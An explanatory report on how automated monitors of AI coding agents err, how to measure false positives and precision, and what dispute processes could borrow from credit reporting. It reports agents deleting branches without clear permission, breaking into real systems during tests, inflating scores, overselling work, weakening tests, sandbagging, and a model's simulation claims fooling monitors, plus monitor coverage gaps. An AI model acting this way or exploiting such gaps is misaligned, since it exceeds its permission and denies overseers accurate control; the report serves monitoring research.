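# Error rates and dispute processes for automated monitors that flag AI agent misbehavior

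## What does a monitor of AI agents do, and what counts as a wrong flag?

An AI agent is an AI model that completes tasks by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or editing files. Companies let agents write code, operate servers and handle data for hours at a time. No person reads every step, so companies often use a second AI model, called a monitor, to check what the agent does for misbehavior, such as cheating on the task or doing something the user never permitted. A flag is the monitor's recorded judgment that the agent misbehaved, whether or not it blocks anything. A flag on acceptable conduct is a false positive, and it can stop useful work, cause a user to lose access to an account or distort the training of a model.

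US credit reporting is a useful, though imperfect, comparison for monitoring AI agents. It also produces consequential records that can be wrong, researchers have measured its error rates in the field, and federal law has governed disputes for decades.

### A request to clean up branches

An incident in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates most of the difficulties. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work within a software project, some stored on the user's own machine and others on a server that a whole team may share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete those. Anthropic says a monitor should block this kind of action, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only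 the local branches.

The transcript of such a session records the instructions, the agent's reasoning where available, its actions and their results. The operator is the person or organization that runs the agent and is responsible for it. Here the operator could be the developer who typed the request or the developer's employer.

A monitor can catch the deletion before or after it happens. Auto mode works beforehand. It lets the agent read files and edit the project without a check, but sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to a monitor. The monitor first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err toward blocking. If it decides to block, the block stands only after the monitor goes over the same evidence again, reasoning at length. This is a second-stage check, an automatic re-examination of a flag before anyone has disputed it. The arrangement is now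 routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for most individual and team plans in August. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a similar system for the coding agent Codex, which works inside a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer) and must ask a separate reviewer agent before acting outside it.

Other monitors read transcripts after the session, too late to prevent the agent's actions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use them on their own staff's agents. The monitor flags suspicious activity, and human reviewers decide whether it is concerning and how to respond. People see only a fraction of the flags. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a second stage that filters out common sources of false positives and passes the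 most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. Such a filter can also discard correct flags. The monitor flagged two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted computing jobs in bulk, but the second stage did not pass them to the researchers.

### What a flag sets off

The mildest consequence of a flag is a retry. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer path, so a false positive leads to a single retry, according to Anthropic. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Codex halts after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures for OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720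 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The agent found another way forward after 4 of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

Codex users can also override a denial to get an action through, but OpenAI limits the override to one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse. This falls short of a dispute, which is a formal claim by an affected party that a flag or record is wrong. A dispute would call for a new review of the flag and perhaps a corrected record.

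A flag may alert a person or affect a user's account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after several Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, the company built a monitor for its test environments that blocks the flagged action, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* page warns that signs of suspicious activity may lead to temporary limits on access during a review, and that legitimate security research may occasionally set off the safeguards.

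Developers can also use a monitor's judgments to discourage cheating during reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a judge prompted to score, from 0 to 10, how strongly a response engages in "reward hacking", which means manipulating its evaluation instead of doing the task. If developers penalize what such a judge flags, they also penalize acceptable work that it flags by mistake, and no user is there to object.

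### Counting right and wrong flags

Four measures describe how well a monitor does. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable conduct | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 sessions |

- The **base rate** is the share of all sessions that really are misbehavior: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
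- **Recall** is the share of real misbehavior that the monitor flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. Some developers report the false negative rate instead, which is the remaining 20%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of acceptable sessions that the monitor flags: 19 of 950, or 2%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: 40 of 59, or about 68%.

The last two are easy to confuse. This monitor wrongly flags only 2% of acceptable sessions, yet about a third of its flags are wrong. Rates per action and rates per session also aren't comparable, because a session may contain hundreds of actions. Auto mode's published rates are per action.

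All four measures assume that someone knows which row a session belongs in, but a reviewer can mistake a correct flag for a false positive. Anthropic found that in some cases its staff had dismissed flags on defective training environments as false positives, which left the environments in use longer than they should have been.

### Four ways a flag can be wrong

A flag is wrong if the event it describes did not happen, such as when the monitor flags the agent for deleting branches on the server but the agent only listed them. This is the simplest error to settle, because anyone with the log can compare the flag's description with the recorded actions.

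A flag is harder to judge when its verdict is right but its explanation is wrong. In the simulated office task in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), an agent matches orders to delivery records and sees a score for the share it has completed. The agent can inflate the score by adding orders that nobody asked for and completing those. A small monitor with access to the full log flagged all 25 scripted examples of this trick and none of 25 similar but honest episodes. However, its explanations referred to things the agent had never done. In an earlier batch, some included the false statement that the agent had removed required orders. An operator who disputed such a flag would be right that the stated reason was false, but the agent would still have inflated its score. A dispute process therefore has to decide whether it is reviewing the explanation or the agent's conduct.

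A second possibility is that the agent did delete the branches but had permission to. If the user had written "including the ones on the server", the log would show that permission. *SNARE* (2026), a method for generating tests of coding agents, distinguishes between cases where the user's words and the surrounding files allow an action, forbid it or do not address it. The last case is the usual one. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the limits from context.

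If the record does not show that the user authorized an action, whether a flag is wrong depends on what the monitor is supposed to assume. Anthropic instructs its monitor to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches does not cover a mass deletion. A user who had meant to include the server branches would call the block a false positive, but under Anthropic's rule it was correct because the user had not said so. Logs cannot settle whether permission means what the user said or what the user wanted. Sometimes permission also comes from a source the monitor does not check, such as a team policy or a spoken conversation. Auto mode's monitor does not receive the results of the agent's tool calls, because those can carry hostile instructions. If the agent names a job that the user never mentioned, the monitor cannot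 determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it, though a reviewer with the whole transcript often could.

The third kind of error is flagging an honest failure as misbehavior. An honest failure is a poor or wrong result that the agent reached without cheating or exceeding its authority. Kezendirane uses three scripted episodes of the order task to show how similar the two can look. In each, the visible score is perfect but only three of the six orders are right. In one episode, the agent worked through all six orders and made mistakes in three. In another, it completed three and marked all six as done. In the last, it completed three and removed the rest from the list. To tell these cases apart, Kezendirane undid the suspected manipulation in the final state and recalculated the score. The score fell to one half in the two episodes with manipulation and stayed perfect in the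 one with ordinary mistakes.

That test needs a complete log and a known trick to undo, and even then it shows what the agent did to the score but not why. Kezendirane says that the labels cannot separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion. The agent's own reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In its first report on the break-ins during security tests, Anthropic concluded from the models' reasoning that they appeared to have believed their targets were simulated. In a later assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief from the models' statements alone.

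Not every innocent error should count as an honest failure. Anthropic uses the phrase "honest mistakes" for cases where an agent misjudges what its action will affect, such as mistaking a shared branch for its own. An agent that deletes the shared branch has exceeded its authority even if it believed the branch was its own, so a flag on the deletion is correct.

Finally, a flag may identify real misbehavior but attribute it to the wrong agent or user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes which agent caused an outcome from who authorized it. Both are hard to determine when agents delegate. Suppose a lead agent tells a helper agent to delete the branches. In the helper's session, the lead agent's instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so the deletion looks fully authorized. Auto mode therefore also runs a check when one agent delegates to another.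 *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records the helper's action but not which agent started the task. Similarly, if two colleagues share an access key, a flag on the account may be attributed to the one who did nothing.

Good records are enough to settle many of these cases, but not all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Sometimes no single step is decisive, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

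### The comparison with credit reporting

When a person in the United States takes out a loan or a credit card, the lender usually reports the account to one or more credit bureaus, which are companies that compile reports on consumers' borrowing. The three largest are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A business that supplies the data, such as a bank or a debt collector, is called a furnisher. The bureau matches each item to a person's file and sells reports to other lenders, which use them to decide whether to lend and at what price.

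Consumers do not write their own credit files. An entry may report an on-time payment as late, or list a debt that belongs to someone with a similar name, and the consumer then faces consequences from a lender that had no part in the error. The consumer can dispute the entry, and the law then requires a reinvestigation, which is a new examination of the disputed item.

| Credit reporting | Part played | Monitoring of agents |
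|---|---|---|
| Furnisher | Supplies the adverse item | Monitor |
| Credit bureau | Keeps the item and passes it on | Store of flags, such as a log or an account record |
| Lender | Makes a decision using the item | Whoever acts on a flag: a blocking system, a reviewer, an account team, a training team |
| Consumer | Bears the consequence and may object | Operator or user |

Three of the four kinds of wrong flag have close counterparts in credit reporting. An on-time payment reported as late is an event that did not happen, a namesake's debt is a wrong attribution, and a payment that the lender had agreed to postpone is authorized conduct. Honest failure has no good counterpart, since a late payment is late whether the borrower was careless or ill. The furnisher, bureau and lender are also often separate businesses, whereas one AI company may build the agent, run the monitor, keep the flags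 and act on them.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that an agent has no legal standing. It cannot hold a right to dispute a flag, so an operator or user has to dispute it, and someone must first establish who that is. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has asked for comments on how organizations should identify, authorize and audit agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would examine ways to trace an action to a particular agent and then to the human authority that delegated the permission.

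Reviewers usually have better evidence for checking a flag on an AI agent than for checking a disputed credit report. A credit bureau holds a summary of an account from the company that reported it, while the proof of payment is kept elsewhere. An agent's actions are usually logged in full, so a reviewer can check what happened, even months later and across many logs. Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts when it looked for further break-ins.

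But the agent, unlike a borrower disputing a bank's records, writes part of that evidence, and it may have reason to mislead a reviewer, for instance when it can finish its task only if the reviewer approves. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read agents' reasoning on the transcripts of the break-ins, and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Auto mode guards against this by removing the agent's own prose before the monitor judges an action, but this also removes truthful explanations of acceptable actions.

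## How often are monitors of deployed agents wrong?

Published false positive rates for monitors of coding agents range from 0.4% to 19.8%, and both of those figures are for Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic measured the lower rate on its employees' everyday work. Outside researchers measured the higher rate on requests they had deliberately made ambiguous. Much of the other data companies publish about their monitors consists of approval rates and alert counts, which are not error rates. Outsiders cannot tell from any of these figures what share of flags in ordinary use are correct.

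### False positives in everyday work

In March 2026 Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from its employees' sessions. The monitor's quick first stage blocked 8.5% of the acceptable calls. A slower second stage checked those blocks and lowered this false positive rate to 0.4%. If nearly all of the calls were acceptable, the second stage cut the number of wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40.

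The second stage also withdrew some correct flags. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its authority, the monitor's miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage thus withdrew about 95% of the wrong flags and about 11% of the correct ones.

With 10,000 calls, sampling error hardly matters compared with how the calls were labeled, and Anthropic does not explain how it decided which ones were acceptable. Anthropic built auto mode partly because users accept 93% of permission prompts and tend to stop paying close attention. If it treated every call that an employee let through as acceptable, and some of those calls were misbehavior, the monitor's correct blocks would count as false positives and the true rate would be below 0.4%. If reviewers instead read the monitor's reasons before labeling a blocked call, they may have accepted wrong blocks because of those reasons, and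 the true rate would be higher.

The denominator is also uncertain because Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 calls include the file reads and project edits that auto mode never checks. If they do, the monitor wrongly blocks more than 0.4% of the acceptable actions it checks.

Anthropic has changed the monitor since then. It now receives more information about the code repository, and it never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. Either change could affect the false positive rate, but Anthropic's August article doesn't include a new one. In the article, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, have included a block since mid-May, and cites this as evidence that auto mode works "without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure cannot support that conclusion because it doesn't show how many blocks were wrong.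 At a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 acceptable actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. If Gusto's sessions were about that long, wrong blocks alone could account for the 10% figure, though it is equally compatible with every block being correct.

### Why an approval rate is not a false positive rate

OpenAI's main figure for Auto-review, the reviewer agent in Codex, is its approval rate, which Trębacz and colleagues report as 99.1% for requests to act outside the sandbox. The remaining 0.9% is the false positive rate only if every request was acceptable. Correct denials lower the approval rate as much as wrong ones do, and approving misbehavior raises it, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

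OpenAI's illustrative snapshot has the same limitation. It shows 7 denials in 720 reviews but not whether they were correct, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if the agent was about to do damage each time, to about 1%, if every denial was a mistake.

For the 99.1% figure, OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions with requests that users had approved in March 2026. Auto-review denied 0.9% of those requests. Some of those denials were probably correct, because the same article lists fatigue and lack of expertise among the reasons why users approve commands they don't fully understand. The 0.9% is therefore better read as a rough ceiling on the false positive rate than as an estimate of it. OpenAI also tracks how often users override a denial, which would show how many denials users thought were wrong, but the article gives no number.

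Trębacz and colleagues give a second approval rate, 99.93%, which counts the many actions inside the sandbox that Auto-review never examined. Auto-review denies 0.9% of the actions it examines, or 0.07% when the unexamined actions are included. Comparing either rate with Anthropic's 0.4% would not rank the two products fairly, because Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's fixed rules send different mixes of actions to their monitors, and only Anthropic's figure is meant to exclude correct blocks.

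### Misbehavior that gets through

A monitor that flags almost nothing will have a low false positive rate, so that rate has to be read together with recall. The evidence on recall from real work is limited. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A miss rate of 17% is about 9 of the 52, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% is not a whole number of actions out of 52, which suggests an average over repeated runs, though Anthropic does not mention any. More importantly, the set contains only misbehavior that somebody noticed. The monitor may be more likely to miss actions that were too subtle for employees to notice.

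In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the monitor counted this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions, but no rewording did more good than harm. It also tried a version that received the agent's actions without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had clearly asked for.

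Synthetic tests can include more cases and label them with more certainty, because the tester writes the misbehavior. On 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, auto mode's miss rate was 1.8% after the first stage and 5.7% after the second. In Anthropic's August study, which also tested human approval, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89%. The company also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor against some of these attacks, its miss rate across the whole set fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic does not report whether the stricter version also blocked acceptable work more often.

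Auto-review's recall figures also come from synthetic cases. It denied 90.3% of those in which an agent was overeager, for example by transferring data or weakening security without permission, and 99.3% of those in which hostile text tried to hijack the agent into running code or leaking data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues include attempts to delete or tamper with data. They say Auto-review allowed the missed cases mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with that rating. If so, some of the misses were correct approvals of mislabeled cases.

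All of these recall figures assume that the monitor sees the action, but monitors that read transcripts afterwards often don't. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the company's risk report for February to July, lists how much internal traffic each monitor reads. One monitor covers all the extended reasoning from common agent setups, but sees only the model's output and not the instructions. Another sees both, but reads 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other tool-using traffic and 0.02% of the rest. According to the post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a monitor that never misjudged a transcript would miss 499 out of 500 cases.

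Searches after an incident can have similar gaps. Anthropic found the fourth of its models' break-ins only in August. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, it noticed that its earlier search had left out a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in cases where permission is hardest to judge. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they covered and how much harm a mistake could do. In one, the user gives the exact name of the job to cancel. In a vaguer version, the user says that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could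 use attention".

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated, simulated environments and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Under a fixed rule, each request authorized the agent to touch only items that matched the ticket, owner and environment in the request. Another model, Claude Opus, then checked every action against that rule.

| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it | Total |
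|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized action | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Authorized action | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 204 | 253 |

The monitor blocked 22 of 111 authorized actions, a false positive rate of 19.8%, and missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions, or 81.0%. Ji and colleagues do not report precision, but these counts show that 27 of the 49 blocks, or 55%, were correct. Because 56% of all the actions were unauthorized, blocking at random would have produced about the same precision, so a block in this test gave almost no information about whether the agent had permission.

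Of the 22 wrong blocks, 13 came from one task, restarting services, where the agent often retried blocked commands one at a time and each further block counted as another false positive. Without that task, the false positive rate would be 12.7% and precision 74%. The monitor blocked 34.8% of authorized actions when requests concerned high-impact systems, compared with 9.2% for low-impact ones, but its miss rate was only somewhat lower, at 74.7% compared with 88.1%.

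Several differences help explain why these rates differ from Anthropic's, the largest being the kind of actions judged. Most everyday tool calls are probably easy to judge, and thousands of easy cases keep a false positive rate low. Ji and colleagues, however, left out actions that only read information, and they placed authorized and unauthorized items side by side, often with nearly identical names. They warn that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's and are not evidence of a flaw in its measurement.

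Some misses also came from actions that auto mode never checks. When the agent could not find the command it expected, it often edited the file where the simulated system kept its records. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses. On the 160 actions the monitor examined, its miss rate was still 70.3%, and its false positive rate rose to 31.9%. How often unchecked edits cause misses in practice depends on the project. Editing a file would not normally cancel a job on a real computing cluster, but some teams keep the configuration of live systems in project files.

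The two tests also define permission differently. Under Ji and colleagues' rule, a vague remark about a stale job authorizes the agent to cancel it if the ticket, owner and environment match. Anthropic's rule is stricter and treats even "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. Anthropic might therefore consider some of the 22 false positives correct blocks. The monitor also did not see the results of the agent's tool calls, and without them it often cannot determine who owns a job or a file.

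The labels are fairly reliable, though less so than one might expect from a fixed rule. A person who checked 50 of Claude Opus's labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%, but the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. The researchers also ran each request only once, on the version of auto mode available in April 2026. The study is good evidence that the 0.4% figure does not apply to loosely worded maintenance requests, but much weaker evidence for any particular rate.

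### Counting flags across whole deployments

Monitors that read transcripts afterwards cover far more sessions than any of these tests, but their published results are mostly counts of flags. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reads nearly all of its internal coding agents' transcripts, including their reasoning. Over tens of millions of sessions, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Employees deliberately testing the agents or the monitor triggered many of the moderate alerts.

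Even if every moderate alert was wrong, false alarms at that level affected no more than about one session in 10,000. But the count can't be used to estimate the alerts' precision, which could be anywhere from very low to nearly perfect. The total also includes flags from deliberate tests. Those flags can be correct about what the agent did, but including them overstates how often agents misbehave on their own. The absence of alerts at the top level could mean that nothing so serious happened or that the monitor missed it.

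OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with problems that employees had reported independently. The monitor had flagged all of them, along with other cases that nobody had reported. This is useful evidence about recall, but employees tend to notice conspicuous failures, and the comparison cannot reveal misbehavior that both they and the monitor missed. It also doesn't measure false positives, because without a review of the additional flags, there is no way to tell whether they were problems that employees overlooked or mistakes by the monitor.

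OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the model GPT-6 Astra, announced that a similar monitoring system would cover all external use in which Astra works with tools. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no error rates for the flags, so the comparison is hard to interpret. If both models received the same number of false positives, real misbehavior fell by more than half. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the internal monitors when told to commit sabotage. If the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehavior than of Sol's, the real improvement was smaller.

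For its August article on auto mode, Anthropic also had a model grade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, in this case from May and June 2026, on how much harm each had caused and whether the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions that used auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. These percentages don't establish the pipeline's precision, because Anthropic does not say what the pipeline was looking for, and a session could deserve a flag for something milder. They also don't show how often such harm occurs across all sessions.

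The break-in search is a clearer example of a flag that is not an accusation. Anthropic's first stage searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. A second stage using Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again. The rest should not be counted as false positives, because the first stage did not search for misbehavior.

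*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to a public estimate of how often agents actually misbehave. Zhang examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce, drawn from the public collection SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. An AI judge checked the sessions for "overselling", which means making the work appear more complete or better tested than the transcript supports, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening a test or review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences.

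| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The headline rate of around 2% for each behavior applies only to the public collection. Across both sets, it is closer to 1%. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules that agents could break. Monitor evasion was only possible in sessions where something required a review, so its rate depends heavily on how the users worked.

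Zhang's team took more care over false positives than most. They had an AI model draft the judge's criteria, corrected them by hand, and tried them on 100 randomly chosen sessions, reading the cases the judge rated severe. They also compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on a small set of sessions. After several rounds of revision, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, write the strongest defense of the agent in every severe case and then decide whether the verdict should stand. The team read the disagreements and revised the criteria again. Under the final instructions, the judge must also not rate a case severe if the evidence is uncertain.

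These steps probably removed many wrong flags, but Zhang does not report how often the finished judge was right. Each round tested the criteria on very few severe cases, which mattered most, because at a rate of 2% a random sample of 100 sessions contains only about two for each behavior. The second model examined only sessions that the judge had flagged, so it could not find any that the judge had missed. The judge's errors could therefore have made the published 1.9% and 1.8% too high or too low.

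### What each source measured and left out

Only the independent test of auto mode can be used to calculate precision, and unauthorized actions make up a far larger share of the actions in that test than anyone would expect in ordinary work.

| Source | What it measured | Who or what decided the truth | False positive rate | Precision | Other gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls, 52 real overeager actions, 1,000 synthetic leaks | Unexplained for the 10,000 calls; employees for the 52 actions; test design for the leaks | 0.4% | Not given | Misbehavior that nobody noticed |
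| Anthropic, auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands, synthetic attacks, flagged real sessions | Test design; an AI grader for the real sessions | Not given | Not given | Effect of later changes on acceptable work |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review | Approval of real requests, denial of synthetic misbehavior | Users' approvals; test design | Not given; perhaps 0.9% at most | Not given | Recall on real misbehavior, rate of user overrides |
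| Ji and colleagues, auto mode | 253 actions on ambiguous requests | Fixed rule, applied by an AI judge | 19.8% | 55%, calculated from their counts | Ordinary work |
| OpenAI, internal monitor | Alerts over tens of millions of sessions | Employee reports, for recall only | Not given | Not given | Misbehavior that nobody reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Flags on more than 54,000 simulated tasks | None given | Not given | Not given | Whether the monitor is equally accurate for both models |
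| ai.rud.is, on Anthropic's internal monitors | Share of traffic that each monitor reads | None given | Not given | Not given | Reviewers' verdicts on the roughly 50 cases they read each week |
| Zhang, Transluce | Severe misbehavior in about 8,600 real sessions | AI judge, with human spot checks | Not given | Not given | Severe cases that the judge missed |

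## Why can an accurate monitor still produce mostly false alarms?

When misbehavior is rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if it judges nearly every session correctly. Acceptable sessions then far outnumber misbehaving ones, so a small error rate among them can produce more false flags than correct ones. Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode could not show this effect because more than half of the actions in it were unauthorized.

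### From error rates to precision

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a monitor's precision from the other three measures:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the number of correct flags as a share of all sessions. The denominator adds the wrong ones.

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions, 0.1% of them involve misbehavior, and its monitor has a recall of 95%. The monitor flags 950 of the 1,000 misbehaving sessions. The number of false alarms depends on the monitor's false positive rate on the other 999,000.

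| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.4% | 950 | 3,996 | 19% |
| 0.095% | 950 | 949 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

In the first row, the monitor classifies 95% of all sessions correctly, yet 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. Better recall would hardly help, because catching all 1,000 misbehaving sessions would add only 50 correct flags, and about 50,000 wrong ones would remain.

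Such a flag still raises the probability that a session contains misbehavior almost nineteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.9%. That may justify a closer look at the transcript, but it is a poor reason to suspend someone's account.

Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this problem for software that detects computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging what an alarm means. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, of which 20 come from two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% at the same false positive rate, the share of real alarms drops only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful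 such a system can be.

### Why precision looks better in tests

A test needs many examples of misbehavior to measure recall, so its base rate is usually far higher than in ordinary use, which raises the monitor's precision. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows this effect for a detector of failed agent runs rather than misbehavior, but the arithmetic is the same. In the test data, 87% of runs had failed, and precision was between 0.97 and 0.99. With a recall of 63% and a false positive rate of 10%, the same detector would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

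*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were about safe sessions, across four combinations of monitor and benchmark. If misbehavior is rarer in a real deployment than in those benchmarks, a larger share of the same monitors' alarms would be false.

Another common measure, AUROC, does not depend on the base rate. It is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen misbehaving session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, the score at which the monitor raises a flag. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) objects that nobody would use most of those thresholds. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*,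 instead measure recall while keeping the false positive rate under 10%. That makes monitors easier to compare, but a 10% rate would still produce 99,900 wrong flags in the worked example.

The base rate can also differ between groups of people using the same kind of agent. In the coding sessions that Zhang examined, severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. A monitor with 95% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate would have a precision of about 81% on the first group and 19% on the second. A company that checked its flags only on the first group would greatly overestimate their reliability on the second.

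### Many checks in one session

The worked example treats each session as a single decision, but a monitor that can block actions makes a decision about every action it checks. If each check has a false positive rate of *f* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in *n* acceptable actions is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, a session with 200 acceptable actions checked has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.026% per action, roughly a sixteenth of the measured rate.

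Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. An agent may retry a blocked command several times, or work all afternoon in a folder that the monitor wrongly treats as off-limits. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports that flags cluster within sessions, so the rate per action isn't enough to calculate how many sessions a monitor would stop. The 55% figure is therefore probably too high. If wrong blocks always came in groups of four, for instance, 200-action sessions would still average 0.8 wrong blocks each, but only about 18% of sessions would contain any.

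*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids assuming that errors are independent by calibrating on whole sessions. Its goal was to detect agents heading for a wrong answer, but the procedure would also work for misbehavior. The developer collects sessions known to be good, has the monitor score every step, and keeps only the most suspicious score from each session. The developer then sets the threshold high enough that few of these peak scores exceed it, with a margin for sampling error. This limits the share of good sessions that trigger an alarm, however long they are and however the errors cluster, provided that future sessions resemble the sample.

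A stricter limit on false alarms requires a larger sample of good sessions. By Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, a developer needs at least 59 good sessions to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of good sessions will trigger an alarm. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is about 3,000.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms per session but also makes a monitor miss more misbehavior. *Pre-Crime for Agents* tested a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on sessions in which an agent either leaked information or refused to. With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless actions, the probe caught most of the leaking actions. With a stricter threshold, meant to halt at most 5% of the sessions in which the agent refused, it caught only 10 of 38 leaking sessions by the time of the first leak.

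### AI auditors on transcripts that people had labeled

The best public test of monitors that read whole transcripts uses MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR (2025) built the dataset because it had started using AI monitors in its own evaluations and had no reliable labels to check them against. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and judged 1,014 of those to be benign. METR reports its monitors' results on the reviewed transcripts.

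METR tested how well monitors catch reward hacking, which means cheating on a task, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. At a false positive rate of 5%, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

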